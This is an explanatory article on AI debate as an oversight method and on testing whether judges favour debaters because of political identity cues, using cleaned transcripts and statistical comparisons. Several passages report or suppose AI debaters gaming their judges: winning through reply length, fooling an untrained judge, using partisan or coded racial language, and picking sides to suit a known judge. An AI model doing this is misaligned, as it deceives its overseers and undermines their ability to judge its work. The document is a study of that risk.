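# Removing identity cues from AI debate transcripts and judging them again

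## AI debate, identity cues and the idea of judging a cleaned transcript

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human or AI judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Researchers have mostly tried it on questions with known answers, such as math problems or comprehension questions about a story. Political and moral questions have no known answer, and a judge may vote for the debater who sounds like a member of the judge's own party or social group. One proposed check is to rewrite the debate to remove cues about which group a speaker or position belongs to, have judges decide again, and see whether the verdicts change.

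### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to look for flaws in what the other has said.

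Their running example is a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might not have thought of either point alone but can follow both once a debater raises them, which is why the judge can be weaker than the debaters. The full case for Bali over Alaska is a very large tree of points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it, chosen by two opponents who each had a strong incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point.

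Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computation they need. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm with a modest time limit (polynomial in the size of the question). It can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single AI system's answer, and all problems in PSPACE by refereeing a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains NP and also includes perfect play in games of limited length. They also ran one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time after a debate.

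All of this depends on an assumption about the judge, which Irving and colleagues stated as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They thought it should be tested in each setting.

The verdict can also serve as a training signal. A debater that wins earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes its behaviour more likely next time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A smaller model, which was not trained, judged each exchange eight times. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so a side that won six of the eight earned 0.75 and the other earned 0.25. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked about two percentage points higher than in training without a critic, and it stayed near that peak. Without a critic, the model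 learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell.

### Questions with no answer key

Kenton and colleagues could see that the judge was being fooled because mathematics problems have checkable answers. Most evidence in favour of debate also comes from questions with checkable answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closer to politics by recruiting judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19, but they too scored verdicts on claims that experts had already checked.

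Whether to abolish the estate tax is only partly a factual question. Debaters can be caught making false claims about how much the tax raises or how many farms it touches, but they also have to weigh revenue, inheritance and equality against one another, and no dataset contains the correct weights. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) lists as an open question whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes the problem this creates for testing the method. Debate is most useful where there is no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether the debate reached the right answer.

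In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged AI debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. They could not compute the judge's accuracy on these questions, so they reported how often each debater won and how highly another model rated its arguments. These measures show which debater persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge had good reason to agree.

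So we need another way to tell whether a verdict is sound. Irving suggested one early on, using a hiring experiment. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly varying whether the name sounded white or African American, and employers called back the white-sounding names significantly more often. Nobody knows whether a given résumé deserves a call, but most people would agree that two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same answer. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving applied this to debate, arguing that the method has failed if a winning debater can use the name to make a résumé sound bad. An experimenter can see that failure without knowing whom to hire.

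The same reasoning largely applies to politics. Even if nobody can say whether the estate tax should be abolished, the case for abolishing it should not get stronger or weaker because a Republican made it. A judge whose verdicts don't depend on the speaker's party can still be wrong, since verdicts decided by coin toss would also pass this check on average. The comparison with résumés is also imperfect, because a name gives an employer no legitimate information about an applicant's skills, while a speaker's affiliation sometimes helps a judge decide how far to trust a factual claim.

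### Three kinds of identity cue

An identity cue is anything in a transcript that lets the judge identify which political or social group a speaker or position belongs to. It can take three forms.

- A source label is a stated author, speaker, party or organisation attached to an argument, as in "Republican economists agree that...". An AI debater has no party card of its own, so the label will often belong to somebody it quotes.
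- A partisan marker is a word or phrase that mostly one political side uses. American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax".
- In-group language presents the speaker as one of the judge's own group: "people like us", "families like ours".

One sentence can hold all three: "Republican economists agree that the death tax robs families like ours of what we built."

### Why a debater might learn to use them

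The rules of debate reward a debater for winning the verdict, whether or not its answer is right. If a phrase wins votes, training will tend to make that phrase more common, even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to manipulate. Irving and Askell gave a very similar example of misleading behaviour, in which a system could learn from human feedback to put policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way. Irving and colleagues had already written that the best players would probably try to influence "belief bias", the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They thought this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

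Training has already produced this kind of exploitation with a cruder feature, length. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their early runs, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They fixed this by limiting replies to 150 words. Their debates were about mathematics, so they aren't direct evidence about party labels, but the same exploitation can arise with any judge that has a consistent weakness.

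How much a debater gains from an identity cue depends on the judge. Suppose the phrase "death tax" raises a debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points with Republican judges and lowers it by ten with Democratic ones. On average, the phrase adds nothing if the judges are evenly split and four points if 70% are Republican (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). A debater that can tell which side the judge is on and has an equally effective phrase for each gains ten points with every judge. A single AI judge that always leans the same way is the easiest to exploit, because the same cue works in every debate.

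Some evidence suggests that models adapt to the judge when they know who it is. Carro and colleagues gave debaters a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with the view the debater had expressed earlier, then let the debater choose which side to argue. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. However, these were prompted models choosing a position, which is quite different from trained models choosing their words. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving accepted that telling debaters more about the judge could reveal ways to attack the judge. He still wanted experiments to tell them as much as possible, because a method that is safe only when debaters lack this information may not stay safe with strong debaters.

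If one debater plays on the judge's loyalties, the opponent can point it out, and some judges will correct themselves. This is an advantage of debate over asking a judge directly, but it is weaker against identity cues than against falsehoods because a cue need not be false. The estate tax does fall due after a death, and the economists in the example may well be Republicans, so the opponent has no lie to refute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that a protocol can yield a correct verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys. An opponent whose only goal is to win may also do better by answering with cues of its own.

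### The test and its two questions

In the proposed test, an editor, usually an AI model, rewrites the debate transcript to remove party labels, partisan wording and source names while keeping its claims, evidence and reasoning. Judges then read this cleaned transcript and pick a winner. The verdict change is the difference between their verdicts and the verdicts on the original.

If many verdicts flip after the identity cues are removed, this suggests that identity influenced the judge only if the rewrite changed nothing else that could affect the verdict. A model that rewrites a debate may also smooth its grammar, shorten it or soften its tone, and any of these changes could sway a judge who is indifferent to party.

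The second question is whether anyone can separate identity cues from substance. A cleaned version of the estate-tax sentence might read: "Some economists argue that the estate tax takes a large part of what families have built up." This removes the three cues, but it also removes some substance. The judge no longer learns that the economists share a party, which a careful judge might have used to discount their agreement. The edit drops "robs", which sounded partisan but made a moral claim that the tax is a kind of theft. Some identity remains too, because the sentence is still an argument against the estate tax, and most American readers could guess which party it favours.

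### How far anyone has carried it out

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole test on AI debates, but several from the second half of 2026 have run parts of it.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest in design to this test, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took AI debates about detective stories, rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in a manipulative style (with more jargon or more words, for instance), left the other side's text alone, and compared human verdicts on the altered and unaltered versions. The test would make the same comparison but remove an influence instead of adding one. Their debates also have a known culprit and don't involve political identity.

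In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had AI models respond to simulated left-wing and right-wing speakers defending the same position. But they wrote new arguments for each speaker, so the reasons changed along with the identity. For example, a left-wing speaker might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing speaker because the state is overreaching. Cleaning a transcript is supposed to remove the identity cues while keeping the reasons the same.

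Other studies have removed or avoided identity cues outside debates. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of AI models as sources of political information, replaces real party names with labels such as "Party A" to test whether the names account for unequal treatment. It changes only these source labels and leaves the wording intact. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), researchers had a model write 900 opinionated first-person texts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, with no identity claims and no religious, occupational or regional markers. They scanned all 900 for leftover markers and read 50 by hand. Writing texts without identity cues from the start, as they did, is probably easier than removing cues from existing texts.

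The closest match in procedure is an automated audit in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). A model rewrites a conversation to remove identity markers, status cues and loaded framing. A fresh copy of the audited model then answers the rewritten version, and the audit compares the new answer with the old one. The audit works on chat replies, which have no opposing debaters and no winner. Its instructions say the rewriter must keep identity information that bears directly on the question, as it does for discrimination, legal rights or medical risk. Political debates are often about those subjects, so an editor who cleans one has to decide whether each reference to a group is part of the argument.

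## How to clean a transcript and compare the verdicts

An editor will make such decisions more consistently with a list of cues and written rules. In an invented debate, a city is considering a $9 daily charge for driving into its centre. Debater A argues for the charge and debater B against it. The judges are 800 American voters, half Democrats and half Republicans.

### Listing the cues

Source labels are the easiest cues to find, because the editor can search for the names of parties, politicians and organisations. In-group language usually contains "we", "us" or "our", so searching for those words finds most of it, along with harmless phrases like "our city".

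Partisan markers are harder to spot, since a phrase can sound like plain English to the people who use it. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, counted two-word phrases in speeches to the US Congress from 1873 to 2016 to find the ones that best reveal a speaker's party. There are so many possible phrases that many lean towards one party by chance. The researchers used a statistical penalty to shrink these accidental differences, and tested their estimates on speech they had held back. Chance differences would be a bigger problem for an editor with only a few dozen debates, who should probably borrow a published list.

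*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) builds two such lists from congressional remarks, with 1,000 two-word terms for each party. The Democratic terms include "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican ones include "southern border", "tax increases" and "job creators". An editor can replace only some of these. "Job creators" is a flattering name for employers, so an editor can write "employers" instead. "Minimum wage" is the name of a policy, and Democrats presumably say it more because they raise the subject more. Deleting it from a debate about the minimum wage would delete the topic. Gentzkow and colleagues found that the recent growth in partisan language came more from the parties using different words for the same topic than from their discussing different topics, which is mildly encouraging because an editor can change the wording.

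A national list will also omit terms specific to a local dispute. For the congestion charge debate, the editor could ask a few Democrats and a few Republicans to mark every phrase in the transcript that sounds typical of one side.

### Sorting cues by how much of the argument goes with them

You can usually remove a party name without losing much, as when "The Democrats on the council have this right" becomes "Some council members have this right". But sometimes the party name is the evidence. If debater A says that even the Republicans on the council support the charge, the argument is that people who would normally oppose it now support it, and removing the party name removes that argument.

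An editor who removes a marker like "death tax" needs a replacement, and the replacement frames the issue too. Using "estate tax", the tax's official name, replaces a Republican marker with a Democratic one, since Gentzkow and colleagues list both among the well-known partisan phrases of recent decades.

Debater B has the same problem with "commuter tax", which debater A calls a "charge". To measure how much such wording can affect choices, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber, in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, asked 898 Americans to choose between products that were identical except that one carried a surcharge for its carbon emissions. The surcharge was called a "tax" for some people and an "offset" for others. The name changed the preferences of Republicans and Independents but not Democrats. Columbia Business School (2010) reports that about 65% of Democrats would pay under either name, while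 a similar share of Republicans would pay an "offset" but only 27% would pay a "tax".

If drivers' charges work the same way, B will lose Republican votes when "tax" is changed to "charge", and it will be hard to say whether that is because B lost an identity cue or an argument. "Tax" implies a compulsory payment to the government, while "charge" suggests a price for using something. I know of no word that suggests neither, so the practical answer is to use the term from the debaters' original question in both sides' arguments.

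A more careful experimenter would make a second cleaned transcript with a different neutral term and see whether the result holds. Young and Matthews (2026) took a similar precaution in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, where they used patients' names to signal race and sex to AI models. They gave each group two names, because with only one they could not have told a reaction to the group from a reaction to the name.

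Some cues cannot be removed without damaging the argument. Suppose B says of the congestion charge, "This closes our union halls." The editor can delete "our," which presents B as a union member. But the rest of the sentence both appeals to union members and predicts a consequence of the policy. Deleting it removes one of B's arguments, and changing "union halls" to "some buildings" makes the argument too vague to persuade anyone. The best the editor can do is keep "This closes union halls" and record that a cue remains. Most cleaned transcripts will contain a few of these cues, because policy arguments are very often about what will happen to some group of people.

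### Writing the edit rules

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, offer a useful starting point. They had an AI model rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, to see whether conservatives would receive them better. Their instructions to the model included four rules meant to protect the content:

- Do not add, delete or reorder facts.
- Keep legitimate criticism, and reduce only its emotional intensity.
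- Make at most two edits per sentence unless more are strictly necessary.
- Leave no doubt about whether an outcome is good or bad, so "negatively impact" and not just "impact".

They wrote two sets of instructions around these rules. One allowed only word swaps, and the other let the model rewrite whole sentences. For example, one headline called a Trump move on the Civil Rights Act an "attack" and "a license to discriminate". The word-swap version changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The rewritten version described the attack as a "stance" that is "viewed as permitting discrimination".

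Neither version would suit a debate. Even the word swap changed what the headline accused Trump of doing, because criticising a law is much weaker than attacking it. The recast version turns the writer's own accusation into a report of what unnamed people think, and a debater whose claims were all rewritten this way would sound much less sure than the opponent. The model was also instructed to align the recast version with a conservative communication style, which made sense for an experiment on winning over conservatives but replaces one side's cues with the other's.

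Rules for cleaning a debate therefore need to be stricter about strength. Anger isn't an identity cue, and a debater who calls the congestion charge "a disaster" should still call it a disaster afterwards. For the congestion debate, the rules might be:

- Replace a party, politician or partisan organisation with a general description ("a research institute"), unless the argument depends on the name.
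- Choose one replacement for each partisan marker and use it everywhere, whoever is speaking.
- Change "we" and "our" when they refer to a political or social group.
- Keep every claim, number, piece of evidence and criticism in its original order and at its original strength.
- Where a cue is part of a claim, keep the claim and log the cue.

An editor could also rewrite the turns from an outline. Liu and colleagues generated their debates from a content plan, which set out each turn's points and evidence, and a separate style plan, which controlled the wording. An editor could extract a content plan from a finished debate and have a model write new turns from it in neutral language. This should remove more of the original speaker's manner than small edits would. But it also replaces nearly every sentence, which creates many more chances to change the verdict by accident, so small edits seem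 safer for a first attempt.

### Rewriting both debaters' turns

Here are two turns from the congestion debate, before and after cleaning.

| | Original | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Debater A, for the charge | "The Democrats on the council have this right. A $9 charge would cut traffic in the centre by 15% and raise $60 million a year for buses. Families like ours ride those buses, and we are tired of breathing other people's exhaust." | "Some council members have this right. A $9 charge would cut traffic in the centre by 15% and raise $60 million a year for buses. Families ride those buses, and they are tired of breathing other people's exhaust." |
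| Debater B, against the charge | "'Families like ours' don't all live on a bus line. This commuter tax takes $9 a day from an electrician who has to drive his tools into town, which is about $2,000 a year. Union members who drive to evening meetings will stop coming. This closes our union halls." | "Those families don't all live on a bus line. This charge takes $9 a day from an electrician who has to drive his tools into town, which is about $2,000 a year. Union members who drive to evening meetings will stop coming. This closes union halls." |

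B's turn begins by quoting A. If the editor cleaned only A's turn, B would be quoting words that no longer appear there, and a judge might mark B down for making up a quotation. The cue would also remain in B's turn. So the editor has to change each cue and every later reference to it together. Liu and colleagues could leave one side's turns alone because they were adding a style to the other side. Feroz and Kunst could rewrite each headline in a separate request to the model because no headline referred to another. For a debate, the model should get the whole transcript and the agreed list of replacements in one request.

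Editing is harder when the rebuttal is about the cue itself. Suppose B had said, "My opponent keeps telling you what Democrats think because the traffic numbers are weak." In the cleaned transcript A no longer mentions Democrats, so the complaint makes no sense. If the editor deletes it, B loses a fair criticism. The editor can keep the part that still applies ("the traffic numbers are weak") and log what was removed. If a debate consists largely of such exchanges, it may be better to exclude it, although this loses some of the debates in which identity mattered most.

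The same rules apply to both debaters, but one transcript may need more edits than the other. If A used twelve cues and B used three, the editor will change A's text four times as often. The log should give the number of edits on each side, and the editor should not know who won.

### Checking the claims and the remaining cues

Somebody other than the editor should then list the claims in the original and mark each one as present, altered or missing in the cleaned transcript. They should also check the claims in the cleaned transcript against the original, to catch any the editor added. In the congestion debate, two claims are missing from A's cleaned turn. The judge no longer learns which party's council members support the charge, or that the speaker's family rides the bus. The second omission matters little, because an AI debater has no family.

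Feroz and Kunst used a quicker check, showing 87 conservative readers each headline beside its word-swapped version. The readers rated the similarity of meaning at 5.74 out of 7 on average, but reported a change in the factual claims in 24% of judgments. A debate has more places for an error than a headline because it contains dozens of claims, and one of them may decide it. I would therefore check claim by claim, using readers from both parties because they may disagree about which words express a claim.

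The other check is whether readers can still tell which party each side belongs to. These readers should not also serve as judges. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) includes a nearly suitable question, in which people rate on a nine-point scale whether the "language, tone, or content" of a text favours Democrats or Republicans. For a cleaned debate, separate questions about language and content would be better, because the content is supposed to favour one side. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, where they had an AI model code chat messages separately for partisan content and partisan identity.

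Readers' accuracy will rarely fall to 50%, because the position itself is a clue to the debater's party, as it was with the estate tax. So the sensible baseline is how well people guess from a one-line statement of each position. If 75% guess A's party correctly from that line, 95% from the original transcript and 78% from the cleaned one, the editor has removed most of the clues that the wording added, and the remaining clues come mostly from the position.

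The result also depends on who does the guessing, so one guesser's failure does not show that a transcript contains no cues. *C-QUERI* (2025) reports that AI models with no special training could not guess a questioner's party from exchanges in congressional hearings any better than a simple baseline. But Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small language model as it processed tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the classifier would rank them correctly about 94.5% of the time. Party is harder to guess from speech than from tweets. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that an observer who knew the parties' phrase habits could guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech 73% of the time in 2007–09, up from 57% in 1989–90.

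A trained classifier's success matters more when the judge is an AI model than when the judges are people, because the classifier may detect patterns that no human reader would notice but that an AI judge may also be using. Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine AI models could still detect demographic identity in résumés stripped of identifying details.

### Assigning judges and comparing verdicts

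The researcher now randomly assigns judges to versions within each party. In the congestion example, 200 Democrats and 200 Republicans read the original, and another 200 of each read the cleaned transcript. Taking each judge's party from an earlier survey is better, because asking about it just before the debate may make the judge think about party. Liu and colleagues had their judges read the turns in order, with a minimum time on each. They asked about bias only after the verdict, so that judges would not look for it.

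Suppose the judges vote as follows.

| Share choosing debater A | Original | Cleaned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Republicans | 35% | 45% | +10 points |
| All judges | 52.5% | 53.5% | +1 point |
| Party gap | 35 points | 17 points | −18 points |

The party gap falls by about half. To check whether this could be luck, we calculate the standard error, which is roughly how much the change would vary by chance if we repeated the experiment with new judges. Each share p from 200 judges has a variance of p(1 − p)/200. The four variances add up to (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.45 × 0.55)/200, or about 0.0046. The standard error is the square root of this, about 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5 to 31 points. This is good evidence that the gap shrank, but the size of the fall is still uncertain.

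Cleaning the transcript made Democrats less likely to choose A and Republicans more likely. Because the panel was evenly split, these changes nearly cancelled out and A's overall share moved by only one point, so comparing overall shares alone would miss the effect. If the panel had been 70% Republican and judges in each party had voted the same way, A would have received 45.5% on the original and 50.1% on the cleaned version, changing a loss into a win.

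A researcher should therefore report each party's share separately, as Juncosa and colleagues did with Democratic and Republican ratings of fact-checking notes. Even these shares show only net movement. An eight-point fall among Democrats could mean that 8% of them would have switched away from A, or that 20% would have switched away from A and 12% towards it.

A panel of 800 judges would probably miss a smaller effect. If the true fall in the gap were 9 points instead of 18, the researcher would need about 3,200 judges to get equally strong evidence, because halving the standard error takes four times as many people. A result of "no significant change" from a small panel therefore means little by itself. For example, Young and Matthews found no reliable racial or sex difference in AI models' opioid recommendations, but they reported that their first study could not rule out differences of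 about 20 percentage points.

The 800 judges have also read only one debate, so their verdicts apply only to this one argument over the congestion charge. To draw conclusions about political debates in general, the researcher needs many debates and has to treat the debate as the unit of analysis, since 800 verdicts on one transcript are not 800 independent tests of cleaning.

### One judge for both versions, or separate judges

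Showing each judge both versions would be more efficient than using separate groups. People differ a great deal in how they feel about driving and buses, and comparing each judge's two verdicts removes the effect of those differences. It would also show which judges changed their verdicts, which separate groups cannot.

Judges who see both versions of a debate remember the first when they judge the second. A judge who chose A the first time may choose A again to be consistent, which hides any effect of the cleaning. A judge may also notice that the second transcript is the same debate with the identity cues removed, guess what the researcher is testing, and try to look fair, which can create an effect that the cleaning did not cause. Showing half the judges the cleaned version first helps to balance the order, but it does not stop them from remembering what they read first.

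As a compromise, each judge could read several debates on different topics, some original and some cleaned. Feroz and Kunst used a similar design with headlines. They gave each participant ten headlines and chose at random whether each would appear in its original or rewritten form, so nobody rated the same headline in both forms. They asked how biased the headlines were only at the end. This design keeps part of the efficiency, but a judge who reads several debates may start to notice that only some mention parties. For a single debate, separate judges are the better choice.

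### Why AI judges must judge the unchanged transcript twice

The same AI model can judge both the original and the cleaned transcript if each verdict starts in a new conversation, because the model has no memory of the first version. The researcher can then count how many verdicts in a set of debates flip after cleaning.

But AI judges sometimes also give different verdicts on identical input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI medical agent exactly the same patient description twice, and it recommended intensive care only the first time. Over repeated runs on 16 invented patients, 8.7% of pairs of identical runs disagreed, a rate they call the instability floor. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

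Models that choose between two texts also change their verdicts when they judge the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority. Verdicts on most pairs were fairly stable, but on a minority they were close to evenly split. Researchers often try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word every time. This reduces the changes but doesn't eliminate them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found flip rates at that setting from 0.13% for one judge to 9.7% for another. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. These are older models, so a researcher has to measure the flip rate of the judge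 they are using.

The comparison also has to define a flip the same way throughout. A judge that chooses A in eight runs out of ten departs from its majority verdict 20% of the time, but two of its verdicts picked at random will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The second figure is the one to compare with the rate of flips between an original and a cleaned transcript.

Suppose 18% of verdicts flip after cleaning. When the same judge reads the same transcripts again with no edit, 10% flip. More than half of the 18% is what we would expect from noise alone. It is tempting to subtract, and to say that cleaning changed the verdict in 8% of debates. That could be right, but the arithmetic is stranger than it looks. For a verdict with two options, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

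expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (shift in the chance of choosing A)².

If cleaning raises A's chance of winning a debate from 50% to 60%, the expected flip rate rises by only 0.1², or one percentage point. An effect that small is very hard to detect in a count of flips, so identity may have had an influence even if the flip rate is no higher than the floor. An excess of 8 points could come from a firm reversal in 8% of debates, or from a rise in A's chance from zero to about 49% in a third of debates, since a third of 0.49² is also about 0.08.

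The formula uses the floor for both versions, so the researcher should also judge the cleaned transcripts twice. Cleaning may make a debate closer, and verdicts on closer debates are noisier.

A better test, known as McNemar's test, compares the number of flips in each direction. With 1,000 debates, a rate of 18% gives 180 flips. If they were all noise, about 90 would go from A to B and about 90 from B to A. A split of 120 to 60 would be very unlikely by chance. The test needs only one verdict on each version of each debate. Opposite effects can cancel, as they do in the overall share in the congestion example, so a researcher using simulated Democratic and Republican judges should run the test separately for each party.

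Repeating each verdict and taking the majority also reduces the noise. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-run result 95% of the time, while Ayyagari recommends at least five. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, a majority of five removed 39% of the floor. Repeats are most useful when you want a result for a particular debate. If you want an average over many debates, the money is usually better spent on more debates. Ayyagari found that Gemini's individual verdicts varied between runs but its set of top-ranked models stayed the same in all ten, and that most of the remaining uncertainty came from which questions were in the benchmark.

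The order of the debaters should stay the same in both versions. One of Yagubyan's judges favoured whichever answer came first in 72% of tasks, so changing the order could flip verdicts for reasons unrelated to identity.

Judging an unchanged transcript twice measures how often the verdict flips without any edit. The test also needs a reworded transcript that keeps the identity cues, because a harmless edit can flip verdicts too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions flipped 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1%.

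## What the change in verdicts measures

AI judges also react to rewording that keeps the meaning of political text. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) tested how small, controlled rewrites alter the political stance judgments of AI models. Negations and opposites changed the judgments most, as they should, but rewrites that kept the meaning also changed some judgments. Larger models flipped less often, though they moved more often to a neutral or uncertain answer.

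### The comparison that nobody can observe

The researcher wants to know how removing the identity cues, and nothing else, would change the verdict. An exact answer would require two versions of the congestion charge debate that matched in every claim, number and expression of anger, one with the cues and one without. The original transcript is the version with cues, but the ideal version without them doesn't exist, because the editor also made changes that nobody asked for.

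Using the party gap as the outcome, the quantity of interest is

cue effect = gap on the original − gap on the ideal cleaned transcript.

The researcher can only measure the gap on the original minus the gap on the actual cleaned transcript, which works out as

measured change = cue effect + (gap on the ideal cleaned transcript − gap on the actual one).

The part in brackets is the rewrite artefact, which can be positive or negative. In the congestion example, the measured fall of 18 points could be a true cue effect of 18 with no artefact, a cue effect of 10 with an artefact of 8, or a cue effect of 25 with an artefact of −7.

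Comparing the parties cancels some side effects of editing. If smoother grammar wins debater A three extra points with both Democrats and Republicans, those points disappear when the researcher subtracts one party's share from the other's. An edit can change the gap only if it affects the parties differently, but many edits might. For example, softening an attack on drivers could please Republicans and disappoint Democrats. A single AI judge with no assigned politics has no party gap, so the researcher can't cancel side effects this way.

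The artefact could be large with AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave AI judges twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The median 2026 model changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, slightly more than the older GPT-4o at 8.7. A careful edit should change fewer verdicts than a test built to expose bias, but newer judges are evidently still susceptible.

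The artefact doesn't matter if the aim is to measure the effect of the whole rewrite. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, treat the rewrite itself as the cause under study. For example, an AI model makes a post angrier under instructions to preserve everything else, and the effect is the difference in outcome between the original and the rewritten post. They looked through rewrites by hand for unwanted changes but did not correct the estimate for them. By their definition, 18 points is the effect of cleaning. A city that planned to clean every debate before its judges read it would want that number, but it would still not know how far the judges had relied on identity.

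### Why rewriting twice helps

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, met the same problem with reward models, which are AI models that score answers during the training of other AI models. They wanted to measure how much a reward model responds to a single attribute of a text, such as its length or sentiment. The obvious method, comparing the average scores of texts with and without the attribute, can mix the effect of that attribute with the effects of others. For example, if the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more typos, the difference in scores reflects the model's reaction to both negativity and typos.

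Comparing each review with its own rewrite may not fully solve this problem, because the rewrite can change more than the intended attribute. GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to alter one attribute and "change *nothing* else".

To see how much harm this does, the researchers needed an attribute whose true effect they already knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on its score, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars"), and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the second text to start with a vowel again ("It was great to see some of my favorite stars"),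 and this version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contains typos, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of zero.

For texts that have the attribute to begin with, the method takes four steps:

1. Rewrite the text to remove the attribute.
2. Rewrite the result to put the attribute back.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it.
4. Average this difference over all the texts.

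If R is the score, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites of a text y without and with the attribute, the estimate is

effect = average of [R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))].

The score of the original text does not appear anywhere in it.

If a text lacks the attribute, researchers reverse the order, adding it first and then removing it. Adding party labels to a neutral debate may change verdicts more or less than removing them from a partisan one, so a researcher who wants to know whether identity swayed existing verdicts should start from debates that already contain cues.

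A little algebra shows why the errors cancel. Suppose a text's score is the sum of a part S, which depends on the attribute and on content that rewriting never touches, and a part E, which depends on everything that rewriting may change by accident. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives

S(with) − S(without) + E(original) − E(rewritten).

The difference between the two E terms is the artefact. Comparing the double rewrite with the single one gives

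S(with) − S(without) + E(rewritten) − E(rewritten),

and the last two terms cancel on average.

This argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the direction of the rewrite makes no difference to the errors. The model must be just as likely to fix a typo when removing the attribute as when restoring it, though it need not make the same mistakes every time. The second is that the score is a sum, so an error changes it by the same amount whether the attribute is present or absent. Reber and colleagues offer the proof to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some situations, and they don't claim that the assumptions hold generally.

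Their experiments are encouraging. As they misspelt a larger share of the words in the vowel reviews, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should depend very little on length. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews in steps, starting with no link between length and sentiment and ending with every positive review long and every negative one short. The simple comparison's estimate closely followed this artificial link. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but gradually fell, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

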